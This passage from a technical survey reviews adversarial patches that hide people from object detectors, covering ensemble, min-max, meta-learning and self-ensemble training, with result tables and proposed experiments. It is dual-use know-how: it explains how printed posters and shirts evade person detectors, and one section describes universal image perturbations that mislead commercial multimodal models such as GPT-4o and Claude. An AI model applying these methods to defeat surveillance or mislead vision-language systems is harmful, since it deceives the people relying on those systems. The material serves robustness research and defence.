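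For an ensemble, Wu and colleagues sum this loss over all boxes of all detectors, without weighting the terms or dividing by the number of boxes. A detector with many boxes scoring above −1 can therefore influence the patch far more than one with few.

They trained three ensemble patches. ENS2 used YOLOv2 and R50-FPN, ENS2-r used YOLOv2 and the retrained R50-FPN, and ENS3-r added YOLOv3 to those two. A fourth patch, FTED, started as the finished YOLOv2 patch and was then trained further on R50-FPN alone. The controls included grey squares, random noise and a crop from a Seurat painting that resembles the YOLOv2 patch.

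The table gives the average precision for "person", where lower means a stronger patch. Asterisks mark detectors used to train the patch. The last column is the average over all eight detectors, including those used for training.

| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | R50-FPN-r | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.8 |
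| R50-C4 | 24.5* | 31.4 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5* | 19.6 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 25.1 |
| R50-FPN-r | 21.5 | 25.4 | 18.8* | 17.6 | 37.5 | 23.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 20.0 | 17.8* | 25.7 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.4 | 10.7* | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| FTED | 25.6 | 24.2* | 24.4 | 18.9* | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| ENS2 | 20.0 | 23.2* | 19.3 | 17.5* | 39.0 | 23.7 |
| ENS2-r | 19.7 | 23.3 | 16.8* | 14.9* | 36.3 | 21.9 |
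| ENS3-r | 21.1 | 24.2 | 17.4* | 13.4* | 29.8* | 21.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the ensemble patches outperform the Faster R-CNN patches but do worse than the YOLO patches. On average, however, only the YOLOv2 patch outperforms the ensemble patches, and the YOLOv3 patch does worse than all of them.

R50-C4 and YOLOv3 give the fairest test of adding a surrogate, because neither the YOLOv2 patch nor the ENS2 patch was trained on them. On R50-C4, adding R50-FPN to YOLOv2 improved the attack by about one point, which may be noise. On YOLOv3, it made the attack much weaker. The YOLOv2 patch lowered average precision by 47.5 points from the grey square's 65.6, while the ENS2 patch lowered it by only 26.6.

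Wu and colleagues write that all patches transferred well to retrained versions of their surrogates, but the YOLOv3 patch weakened, its score rising from 17.8 on the original detector to 36.1 on the retrained copy. With the grey square's effect on each detector subtracted, the patch's pattern was less than half as effective on the copy. The YOLOv2 patch scored 25.7 on that copy, so a patch trained on a different architecture beat one trained on the same architecture with different weights.

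Ensemble patches were the strongest in one test, which used two other datasets, Pascal VOC and Inria. The detectors in that test were R50-FPN and R50-C4, however, so it adds no evidence about YOLO models, against which the ensembles had done badly.

### Posters and shirts

To test the patches physically, Wu and colleagues took 630 photographs of people at 15 locations, some holding printed posters and others holding none as a control. The YOLOv2 patch again gave the lowest average precision. It performed poorly when held upside down, which suggests that it exploits something specific in the detectors and that a texture with similar shapes and colours would not be enough.

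One of the posters carried a YOLOv2 patch trained with no random transformations except resizing, a comparison missing from the classifier experiments. The patch trained with transformations did better on average precision, but its advantage was smaller when Wu and colleagues counted how often a person went undetected. Photographs of real posters also vary in angle and lighting, so the gain does not reflect transfer between models alone. The training images also mattered, as a YOLOv2 patch trained on Inria instead of COCO worked very well on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors.

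Sweatshirts printed with patterns trained against YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time, but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts objects without preset candidate boxes, was the easiest to fool with posters but quite robust against the shirts. The ranking of detectors by robustness therefore depended on whether the pattern was on a poster or a shirt.

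### Why the ensembles lost to YOLOv2

Poor transfer cannot fully explain this result, because the YOLOv2 patch also beat ENS2 on the two detectors used to train ENS2. It lowered average precision to 10.7 on YOLOv2 (17.5 for ENS2) and to 21.5 on R50-FPN (23.2 for ENS2). Ensemble training therefore missed a better patch for that pair of detectors.

One possible reason is that Faster R-CNN's loss dominated the sum. The scores are consistent with this. ENS2-r scores much like the patch trained on the retrained R50-FPN alone, beating it by 1.2 to 2.8 points on all eight detectors. Its scores are very different from the YOLOv2 patch's, which it beats by 4.6 points on one detector and trails by 18.2 on another. Adding YOLOv2 seems to have produced a slightly better Faster R-CNN patch. ENS3-r did no better at balancing its surrogates. It was trained on YOLOv3 but still scored 29.8 there, while the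 YOLOv2 patch, which was not trained on it, scored 18.1.

Another possible explanation is that the optimisation mainly produced a patch that fooled the easiest surrogate. The results count against this if YOLOv2 was the easiest, because ENS2 should then have come close to 10.7 on YOLOv2 and done poorly on Faster R-CNN. Instead, it was nearly seven points worse on YOLOv2 and roughly matched the R50-FPN patch on R50-FPN.

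YOLOv2 may have been the better surrogate, and adding any other detector may therefore have made the patch worse. FTED provides the most useful evidence here because its last phase of training used R50-FPN alone. That phase weakened the patch on all eight detectors, including R50-FPN, where average precision rose from 21.5 to 24.2. Following Faster R-CNN's gradients thus did harm even with no other surrogate's loss to conflict with them.

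Too few training steps alone are unlikely to explain the ensembles' results, since FTED had extra training and got worse. A mismatch between the training loss and average precision is more plausible, because the loss covers only Faster R-CNN's first stage while average precision depends on both stages. Wu and colleagues also trained on Faster R-CNN with images 250 pixels on the shorter side and tested at 800, though they chose the smaller size because it gave stronger patches.

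Either the size of Faster R-CNN's loss or the quality of its gradients could have pulled the ensembles towards a weaker patch, and the results in the table don't distinguish between the two. An ensemble with balanced weights would help to do so, but Wu and colleagues report only the unweighted sum. ENS3-r may also have been undertrained, since it had to fool three detectors, and only a longer run could rule this out.

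### Min-max training against the hardest detector

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, let the weights change during training. They took the idea from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, who had tested it on image classifiers. For N detectors, the patch *p* and the weights *w* solve

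min over p, max over w: Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p) − (γ/2) · Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)² + λ · TV(p)

Here φᵢ is the average loss on detector *i*, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The optimiser adjusts the patch to lower the total and the weights to raise it, which puts more weight on the detector that the patch currently fools least. The middle term pulls the weights towards equality. All the weight goes to the detector with the highest loss when γ is zero, and the method becomes plain averaging when γ is very large.

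Suppose two detectors have losses of 0.8 and 0.4. The best weights differ from one half by (0.8 − 0.4) / (2γ), up to a maximum of one half. With γ = 1, the value that Xu and colleagues used, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. With γ = 10 they are 0.52 and 0.48, and with γ at 0.4 or below, all the weight goes to the harder detector.

In Wang and colleagues' procedure, each iteration updates the patch once with the weights fixed, then updates the weights once with the patch fixed. The weight update needs only the detectors' loss values, so it takes very little compute compared with the forward and backward passes through each detector.

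Xu and colleagues optimised a T-shirt pattern and tested it by inserting it digitally into video frames. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial shirt and still found the person in ordinary clothes.

| Training | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the tested detector only | 61% | 74% |
| On the other detector only | 10% | 13% |
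| On both, average loss | 32% | 60% |
| On both, min-max | 47% | 53% |

Compared with averaging, min-max gained 15 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and lost 7 on YOLOv2. The mean over the two detectors rose only from 46% to 50%, so the method mainly evened out the results. A simpler version of the shirt, trained without a model of how cloth deforms, similarly gained 16 points on Faster R-CNN and lost 4 on YOLOv2. The min-max pattern was also weaker than patterns made for each detector alone, by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 21 on YOLOv2.

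The averaging result helps to separate two causes of imbalance, different loss scales and one detector being harder to fool, which are mixed together in Wu and colleagues' sums. Xu and colleagues used the highest "person" probability as the loss for both detectors, so both losses lie between zero and one however many boxes a detector produces. Averaging them still gave a patch that was far less effective against Faster R-CNN than against YOLOv2, so similar scales are not enough to balance the attack when one detector is harder to fool.

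Min-max also does not correct for unequal loss scales, so the losses must be made comparable first. It gives more weight to the largest loss, and if that loss is large only because it sums over many boxes, the method would increase the influence of a detector that already dominates. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) later applied min-max weights to summed detection scores, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still adjusts weights during training so that models with large losses do not dominate.

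Neither ensemble result measures transfer, because Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 were both surrogates. The rise on Faster R-CNN from 10% to 47% shows the effect of adding a previously held-out detector to the training set, and gives little evidence about performance on a third detector. Xu and colleagues filmed printed shirts on moving people, but each shirt carried a pattern made for a single detector, so the min-max pattern has only digital results.

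The shirts did benefit greatly from one kind of augmentation, modelling the deformation of cloth, which raised success from 34% to 61% on Faster R-CNN and from 48% to 74% on YOLOv2. Wu and colleagues found that a similar warp made their patch worse, on both posters and clothes, and attributed this to harder optimisation. Xu and colleagues took their warps from videos of people moving in a checkerboard shirt, whereas Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling, so the realism of the warps may explain the benefit for the shirts.

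### Patches made separately for each image

In a 2020 competition run by Alibaba and Tsinghua University, entrants tried to use patches to hide all the objects in 1,000 photographs from YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, while changing less than 2% of each image's pixels.

*DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020) came second with thin grids and star-like shapes spread over the objects. Its published algorithm attacks one detector at a time. The "ensemble" row in its results reports the best-scoring patch shape for each image, not an attack on combined detectors.

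In *Object Hider*, Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020) added up the confidence scores of several detectors. They also wanted to combine the detectors' perturbations to choose where to place the patches, but found that these differed in magnitude and were hard to balance, so they used a vote over candidate positions instead. The competition tested transfer on two hidden detectors, but Zhao and colleagues report scores only for the two known ones.

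Both teams optimised new patches for each photograph. Their results show that small patterns can defeat a known detector on a known image, which is much easier than making one universal patch that works on an unfamiliar detector.

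## Meta-learned starting patches and simulated unseen models (2021 onward)

The ensembles described so far lower an average loss over a fixed set of detectors, without checking whether a change that helps against some of them also helps against another. In 2021 several groups added such a check to the optimisation using ideas from meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one in a few steps. They reported large gains on held-out classifiers, but almost all of their experiments used faint perturbations of whole images rather than patches.

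### MAML and Reptile

Meta-learning has two levels. The inner level is ordinary training on one task. The outer level adjusts that training's starting point so that a few inner steps give a good result on any task. For patches, a task could be one surrogate model, one target class or one batch of images.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced the best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017. Let *p* be the starting patch, and let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on two batches of images for the same task. The inner step is

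p′ = p − α ∇L₁(p)

where α is the step size. The outer step then changes *p*, not p′, to lower the loss that remains after the inner step:

p ← p − β ∇ₚ L₂(p′)

Because p′ depends on *p*, the chain rule gives

∇ₚ L₂(p′) = (I − αH) ∇L₂(p′)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of L₁. The term with H needs an additional backward pass, and it becomes expensive when there are many inner steps. A first-order version of MAML leaves it out.

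Nichol, Achiam and Schulman simplified the method further in 2018 with Reptile. As *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) explains, Reptile takes its outer update directly from the result of the inner training. The optimiser runs K ordinary gradient steps from *p*, arrives at a patch p_K, and moves the start part of the way there:

p ← p + σ (p_K − p)

Suppose a patch has two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and there are two surrogates. Model A's loss is (p₁ − 0.9)² + (p₂ − 0.1)², so a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel fool it best. Model B's loss is (p₁ − 0.9)² + (p₂ − 0.9)², so two bright pixels fool it best. With α = 0.25, each gradient step covers half of the remaining distance to the best patch for that model. The table shows one Reptile step with K = 2 and σ = 0.25, averaged over the two models.

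| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting patch | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model A, after one step | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Model A, after two steps | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model B, after one step | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model B, after two steps | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the two end points | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| New starting patch | 0.575 | 0.50 |

Adapting the patch to either model increases pixel 1, so its starting value rises. The two models move pixel 2 in opposite directions, so it stays in the middle. After many such steps, the starting patch approaches (0.9, 0.5). This isn't the best patch for either model, but two more gradient steps on either one make it a good patch for that model. A good starting patch can therefore be weak before it is adapted.

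A loss ensemble would reach the same point here, because the two losses are equally steep. If model B's loss on pixel 2 were three times as large, the average loss would be lowest with pixel 2 at 0.70, much closer to B's preferred value. Reptile with ten inner steps of size 0.1 would settle at 0.52, because ten steps bring each end point close to that model's best patch, however steep the loss. Reptile can therefore reduce the kind of imbalance that Cai and colleagues corrected with weights. It loses this advantage with a single inner step, because it is then equivalent to ordinary training on the average loss.

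Researchers have used meta-learning in two ways. Some learn a starting patch or perturbation, which an attacker then adapts with a few more steps. Others simulate transfer at each update by making a temporary perturbation on some of the surrogates and correcting it on another, which stands in for the unseen model. Only the second approach aims directly at transfer, because a starting patch is most useful to an attacker who can take gradient steps on the target model.

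### A thousand starting patches for a defence

The best-documented experiment with meta-learned patches is a defence. In adversarial training, developers attack a model at every training step and train it on the attacked images. This is too slow for universal patches, because a strong patch takes many steps to optimise and goes out of date as the model's weights change. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) therefore store 1,000 starting patches, or meta-patches, and update them along with the model.

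At each training step, their method draws five meta-patches at random and picks the one that causes the highest loss. It then strengthens this patch against the current weights with five gradient steps. The model trains on an image with the strengthened patch, and a Reptile update moves the stored meta-patch a quarter of the way towards the strengthened version. Each meta-patch has its own target class and step size, which makes the stored patches less likely to become copies of one pattern.

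Metzen and colleagues tested the defence on Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixel images), with patches covering about 14% of each image. The main competing method, universal adversarial training, keeps a single patch and updates it one gradient step at a time. The table gives classification accuracy, so higher figures mean a stronger defence. One attack starts from random noise, one starts from a crop of a real image, and one uses a patch transferred from elsewhere. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across these three attacks and a fourth that uses a low-frequency filter.

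| Training | No patch | Noise start | Image-crop start | Transferred patch | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| Same, meta-patches started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 52% | 23% |
| Same, one inner step | 58% | 55% | 53% | 46% | 45% |

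The rival defence kept 41% accuracy against patches that started as noise but only 9% against patches that started as image crops. Even transferred patches harmed this model more than patches optimised from noise. Testing only patches that start as noise can therefore badly overstate a defence's robustness.

The starting patch mattered for the new defence too. Worst-case accuracy fell from 53% to 23% when its meta-patches began as noise instead of real images. It fell only to 45% with a single step of inner training, which brings the method close to joint training. Starting from real images thus contributed more than the extra inner steps that distinguish meta-learning from joint training.

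Metzen and colleagues also defended a YOLOv3 traffic light detector, using ten meta-patches. A universal patch covering 0.45% of the image cut the undefended detector's mAP from 41 to 9. Mean recall fell much less, from 47% to 37%, so most of the damage came from false detections. Training with meta-patches initialized from image crops gave an mAP of 38 under attack, compared with 26 for universal adversarial training.

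The meta-patches in these experiments adapt only to successive versions of one network, not to a different architecture. The experiments show that the starting patch can determine whether an attack looks weak or strong, but they do not show that a meta-learned patch transfers better than an ordinary one.

### A shared start that needs the target's gradient

Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, applied MAML to faint perturbations of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of seven networks, they used 100 training images to learn one starting perturbation that would cause errors after one more gradient step. To attack a test image, they added the starting perturbation, computed the gradient for that image on the target network and took one step. The baseline took its single step from the unaltered image.

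They then tried every start on every network. The table gives each network's accuracy after the step, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Target network | No learned start | Start learned on the target | Starts learned on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 29.3% | 22.0% | 22.5–23.7% |
| VGG19 | 49.4% | 36.1% | 32.7–37.2% |
| ResNet18 | 41.4% | 20.3% | 21.3–24.9% |
| ResNet50 | 35.7% | 17.4% | 16.1–19.6% |
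| DenseNet121 | 35.5% | 20.8% | 20.7–24.2% |
| SENet | 38.2% | 17.6% | 18.0–20.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.8% | 16.3% | 16.9–20.2% |

Yuan, Chen and Yu call the perturbations model-agnostic. The table supports this as a claim about starting points, since a start from another network is nearly as good as one from the target itself. On VGG19, five of the six starts from other networks are better than VGG19's own.

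Every result in the table was measured after a gradient step on the target model, so these are white-box attacks and do not show black-box transfer. Measuring transfer would require the accuracy with the borrowed starting perturbation alone, before that step. The step also tailors the perturbation to each image, so it is no longer universal. The comparison lacks a random starting perturbation of the same size, so some of the gain may come simply from not starting at the original image.

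Fu, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, compared a learned starting perturbation with a random one. They learned the start on four CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked a fifth, estimating its gradients from up to 600 queries per image. On VGG13, targeted success was 96% with the learned start and 88% with a random one. The learned start reduced the average number of queries by 33% to 57%, depending on the model attacked.

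A learned start therefore helps more than a random one, at least for an attacker who can query the target. Fu and colleagues mention that the starting perturbation succeeded on some images without any queries. The share of such images would measure transfer directly, but the reported success rates also count images that needed queries.

### Rehearsing transfer on the surrogates

*Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a transfer test in each update. The attack draws six classifiers at random from a pool of ten. In the meta-training stage, it takes several steps, usually five or eight, against the combined outputs of five of them. In the meta-test stage, it takes one more step against the sixth, starting where the earlier steps ended. It then adds only the change from that last step to the image as it was before the update.

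The attack thus discards the steps it took against the five models. Those steps only move the image to where an attack on known models would have taken it, and the sixth model's gradient there indicates what such an attack still lacks.

A first-order approximation gives the reasoning behind this. Let J₆ be the sixth model's error, which the attacker wants high. Let *g* be the gradient of the five models' error at the current image *x*, and g₆ the gradient of J₆. For a small step α,

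J₆(x + αg) ≈ J₆(x) + α g · g₆

The first term is large when the image already fools the sixth model. The second is large when the two gradients point the same way, so that a step that helps fool the five models also helps fool the sixth. It is negative when the gradients point in opposing directions, which is called gradient conflict. The attack follows this objective only roughly because, like first-order MAML, it ignores how the temporary steps depend on the image they started from. The product g · g₆ also grows when the gradients get larger, even if their directions agree no better.

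Yuan, Zhang and colleagues combined the method with three existing attacks and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The plain versions of these attacks used all ten surrogates as an ordinary ensemble. The table gives average success on six held-out classifiers for untargeted attacks and on five for targeted ones.

| Base attack | Untargeted, plain | Untargeted, rehearsed | Targeted, plain | Targeted, rehearsed |
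|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 67% | 71% | 3% | 9% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 85% | 89% | 19% | 48% |
| The same with blurred gradients | 92% | 95% | 24% | 38% |

Better transfer may not fully explain the large targeted gains. With input diversity, targeted success on the surrogates also rose, from 67% to 95%. Without rehearsal, the attack failed on a third of its own training cases, so it was not well optimised, and the rehearsed version takes many more gradient steps. For untargeted attacks, the strongest combination took 67 seconds per image instead of 19. With a quarter of the updates, it took 21 seconds and still beat the plain attack by about two points on held-out models, so extra computing explains some of the gain but probably not all of it.

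The ablation also does not isolate the effect of giving the sixth model a separate role. Average held-out success was 95% for the full method and 92% without the meta-test stage, but the version without that stage is the plain ensemble attack, which also lacks the temporary steps and the random choice of models. A better comparison would keep the temporary steps and take the last one on a model already used in the earlier ones.

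Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also measured how well their perturbations align with the gradients of three held-out models. The cosine similarity was between 0.07 and 0.11, compared with between −0.10 and −0.07 for the plain attack. This fits their explanation, but the plain attack still fooled the same three models on more than 96% of images, so cosine similarity predicts attack success poorly.

#### Training a model to be attacked

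Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, keep a standard attack and change the surrogate. They train a new network, the meta-surrogate, so that adversarial examples made on it fool the real surrogates. With weights θ, the network M solves

max over θ: E[ Σ Lᵢ( A(M, x) ) ]

where A(M, x) is the adversarial example that an attack on M produces from the image *x*, and Lᵢ is the error it causes on real surrogate *i*. Training sends the gradient back through the real surrogates and through every step of the attack to M's weights. Standard attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so Qin and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth approximation during training.

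On CIFAR-10, with eight surrogates and eight held-out models, attacks on the meta-surrogate succeeded 95% of the time on average. The best attack run directly on the surrogates reached 84%, and a rival method that trains a perturbation generator reached 92%. The ImageNet results with a single real surrogate are more uneven. The table shows the average over six held-out models, alongside the best competing attack for each surrogate.

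| Real surrogate | Best competing attack | Meta-surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 43% | 64% |
| Inception v4 | 50% | 62% |
| ResNet-152 | 55% | 63% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55% | 34% |

Qin and colleagues report their gains in relative terms, which makes them look larger. For example, an improvement of "131.1%" on one adversarially trained network is a rise from 29.3% to 67.7%. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, their method did worse than the best competitor on all six held-out models. They suspected that their small ResNet was a poor match for this surrogate, so they replaced it with a small Inception network. This raised the average to 51%, which was still below the competitor's.

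The method would be difficult to apply to universal patches, because optimising one usually takes thousands of steps. On CIFAR-10 the method worked best with seven attack steps inside training and tended to get worse with more. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of differentiating through a long sequence of steps.

#### Rehearsal with one surrogate

*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021) simulates transfer to unseen models using variants of a single classifier. Some variants apply the random resizing of input diversity, while others change how gradients flow back through the network. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, and the attack scales down the gradient through the block by a random amount. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged but gives each variant a different gradient.

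At each update, the attack averages the gradient over one group of variants and takes a temporary step. At the new point, it averages the gradient over another group. The actual update adds the two averages, so unlike the method of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, it includes the first group's gradient.

The ablation removes one component at a time. The figures are average success rates on held-out classifiers, given separately for ordinary networks and for four networks trained partly on adversarial examples.

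| Version | ResNet-50 surrogate, ordinary | ResNet-50 surrogate, adversarially trained | DenseNet-121 surrogate, ordinary | DenseNet-121 surrogate, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing attack | 79% | 39% | 80% | 44% |
| Full method | 87% | 46% | 86% | 57% |
| No random resizing | 84% | 42% | 86% | 53% |
| No meta-learning | 74% | 29% | 76% | 38% |
| No model variants | 58% | 28% | 64% | 35% |

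Success on the surrogate barely changed, at 99.8% or more. Without meta-learning, the attack does worse than its best competitor, which is the clearest evidence among the three methods that meta-learning itself helps. The model variants contribute even more on ordinary networks, which makes sense because meta-learning on near-identical copies of one network would do little to help the attack transfer to others. However, the full method averages at least 50 gradients per update, so removing meta-learning is a fair test only if the reduced version still averages as many.

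*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) targets systems that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. It extends the simulation of unseen models to unseen datasets by training on tasks that differ in both.

### Physical attacks and multimodal models

*Meta-Attack* (Feng, Wu et al., 2021) applied meta-learning to physical attacks. Each training task combines a target model with one set of images for adapting the attack and another for testing it. Training also simulates colour and shape distortions. The attack then generalises to new images and models after access to a few digital and physical images. The method treats an unfamiliar model as a new task with a few examples to learn from, which is an easier setting than transfer without adaptation.

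According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), two physical attacks on face recognition, Adv-Makeup and AdvEye, also use meta-learning to reduce overfitting and improve black-box transfer. Makeup is plainly visible and covers a limited area, so it resembles a patch more than a faint perturbation does. But attacks on face recognition don't have to suppress overlapping boxes, so their success is weak evidence that meta-learning would help against detectors.

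The most direct test of a learned start on unseen models comes from a different field, attacks on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for one faint perturbation that makes a model describe any photograph as if it showed a chosen target image. They use Reptile to learn a shared start over many target images, then adapt it to each target on several open image encoders, using 20 photographs. Neither stage uses the commercial models under attack.

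Lu and colleagues ran the adaptation from the learned start and from zero, for different numbers of epochs. An attack succeeded if a language model judged the commercial model's descriptions of the attacked photograph and the target to be similar enough. The table gives success rates on photographs not used in the adaptation.

| Adaptation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs, from zero | 25.0% | 22.0% | 4.3% |
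| 50 epochs, Reptile start | 54.7% | 49.0% | 11.8% |
| 300 epochs, from zero | 52.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| 300 epochs, Reptile start | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |

A learned start can therefore improve transfer to models that the attacker never uses. Its advantage on GPT-4o shrank from 30 percentage points after 50 epochs to 10 after 300, so a good part of the early advantage came from faster optimization.

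The tasks in this experiment were target images, however, and the surrogates were the same with and without the learned start, so Reptile's training did not include moving from one model to another. Reptile also sampled new photographs for each task, so the learned start could draw on more than the 20 available when training started from zero. The number of photographs can matter a lot, as Lu and colleagues' success rate on GPT-4o rose from 9% with two photographs to 62% with 20. Comparing the learned start with one trained jointly on the same photographs, without Reptile, would show how much of the gain comes from meta-learning.

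### The missing test on unseen detectors

No published experiment appears to compare a meta-learned patch with one trained the same way but without meta-learning, on held-out detectors and without adapting either patch to them. The nearest result is in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, which trains a patch with a Reptile-like step and tests it on six held-out detectors, but that step is only one part of its method.

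The protocol of Huang and colleagues would suit such a comparison because it includes control patches and eight detectors. It also has two test sets beyond its 288 pedestrian images, one from COCO and one from surveillance cameras, which would show whether a gain holds outside the original dataset.

To test rehearsal, researchers could use four of the detectors as surrogates and score the patches on the other four. They would train one patch on the average loss of all four surrogates. For a second patch, they would take temporary steps on three surrogates and correct them on the fourth, changing the roles at each update. Both patches would need the same starting pattern, augmentation and number of forward and backward passes. A third patch would use the same temporary steps, but with the correction on one of the three detectors already used. If the third patch transferred as well as the second,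 holding back a surrogate would have added nothing.

The losses in the ordinary ensemble would also have to be balanced. The correction used by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues follows only the sign of one model's gradient, so a detector with a loss 60 times as large would not produce a larger step. Rehearsal could outperform an unbalanced ensemble for this reason alone.

A test of starting patches would compare a Reptile start, a grey square, an image crop and a patch trained jointly on the same images and surrogates. Each patch would get the same amount of further training on the surrogates, then be tested unchanged on the held-out detectors. The image crop matters because, in Metzen and colleagues' results, changing the starting patch had a large effect without any meta-learning.

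Both tests should score the patches at several points during training. The rehearsed attacks on classifiers used 10 to 40 updates per image, while Huang and colleagues train for up to 1,000 epochs in batches of eight, or about 77,000 updates. That many updates give an ordinary patch time to match a meta-learned one, so meta-learning might only reach the same result sooner.

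## Making one detector do the work of several (2022 onward)

Training on several detectors requires finding suitable models for the same task and running all of them at every step. Huang and colleagues cite both requirements as reasons for using a single detector in *T-SEA* (transfer-based self-ensemble attack). A self-ensemble uses random variants of one surrogate, its inputs or the patch instead of more models. T-SEA varies all three. Its patches transferred much better than those of AdvPatch, the method by Thys and colleagues that it builds on, but much of the improvement came from simpler changes to the training.

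### Varying the image, the detector and the patch

In each training step, T-SEA slightly alters eight photographs, runs the surrogate detector to find the people, and pastes the patch, partly greyed out, onto the centre of each person. It then runs a single randomly perturbed version of the detector on the patched photographs and changes the patch to lower the average object confidence. Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

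All three kinds of variation are meant to reduce overfitting. Altered photographs and perturbed detectors substitute for a larger training sample, and greying out part of the patch is meant to reduce the patch's complexity.

The image augmentation consists of horizontal flips, small rotations, mild cropping and resizing, and slight changes of colour and brightness. Huang and colleagues keep these changes small so that the photographs still look natural. They apply them before pasting in the patch, whereas input diversity transforms images that already contain the perturbation. The augmentation should therefore mainly reduce overfitting to the 614 training images, and only indirectly reduce overfitting to the detector.

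The detector's variants come from ShakeDrop, which Yamada, Iwamura and colleagues (2018), in *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning*, designed to reduce overfitting in image classifiers. It applies to residual networks, whose blocks add their output F(x) to their input *x*. With ShakeDrop, a block computes

x + (b + α − bα) · F(x)

where *b* is a random switch, either 1 or 0, and α is a random number. If *b* is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the block works normally. If *b* is 0, the bracket equals α. For example, a block with input 2 and F(x) = 3 normally returns 5, but it returns 3.5 when *b* is 0 and α is 0.5.

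The switch limits the disturbance. When Yamada and colleagues scaled every block at random without the switch, a 110-layer network misclassified 78% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They also disturb the gradient by replacing α with a second random number in the backward pass. Huang and colleagues keep α in the backward pass but draw a new value for the switch.

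Huang and colleagues set *b* to 1 half the time and draw α between 0 and 2, so the bracket averages exactly 1. Yamada and colleagues recommend ranges for α that are centred on zero, which weakens the blocks on average. A network in training can adjust its weights to compensate, but the surrogate's weights are frozen.

A detector with 20 residual blocks has about a million combinations of normal and scaled blocks, even before α varies. These variants all share the same weights, though, so they are much more alike than separately trained detectors. Before T-SEA, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) attacked many variants of one classifier, made by inserting dropout (randomly switching off units) throughout the network or by perturbing its skip connections.

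In patch cutout, T-SEA covers a randomly placed square of the patch with mid-grey 90% of the time. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so it hides up to 16% of the area. The hidden pixels get no gradient in that step, and the rest of the patch has to fool the detector without them. This should prevent the attack from depending on one small region that happens to exploit the surrogate.

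### The gain from each step

Huang and colleagues trained a patch on the INRIA pedestrian photographs with one of eight detectors as the surrogate, then tested it on the other seven. The ablation used YOLOv5 as the surrogate. The table gives mAP, with each detector's output on unpatched images counted as 100.

| Version | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Mean of seven held-out detectors |
|---|---|---|
| "Enhanced baseline" | 13.39 | 48.25 |
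| With image augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| With patch cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

The seven held-out detectors average 73 when the patch is a plain grey square. The baseline patch's pattern therefore accounts for a drop of about 25 points, and the full method's pattern for a drop of 53.

Of the three steps, cutout gives the largest gain and augmentation the smallest. Augmentation is also the only one that weakens the patch on the surrogate it was trained on. The separate gains on held-out detectors add up to 30.4 points, close to the full method's 28.7, which would suggest that the three steps' effects hardly overlap.

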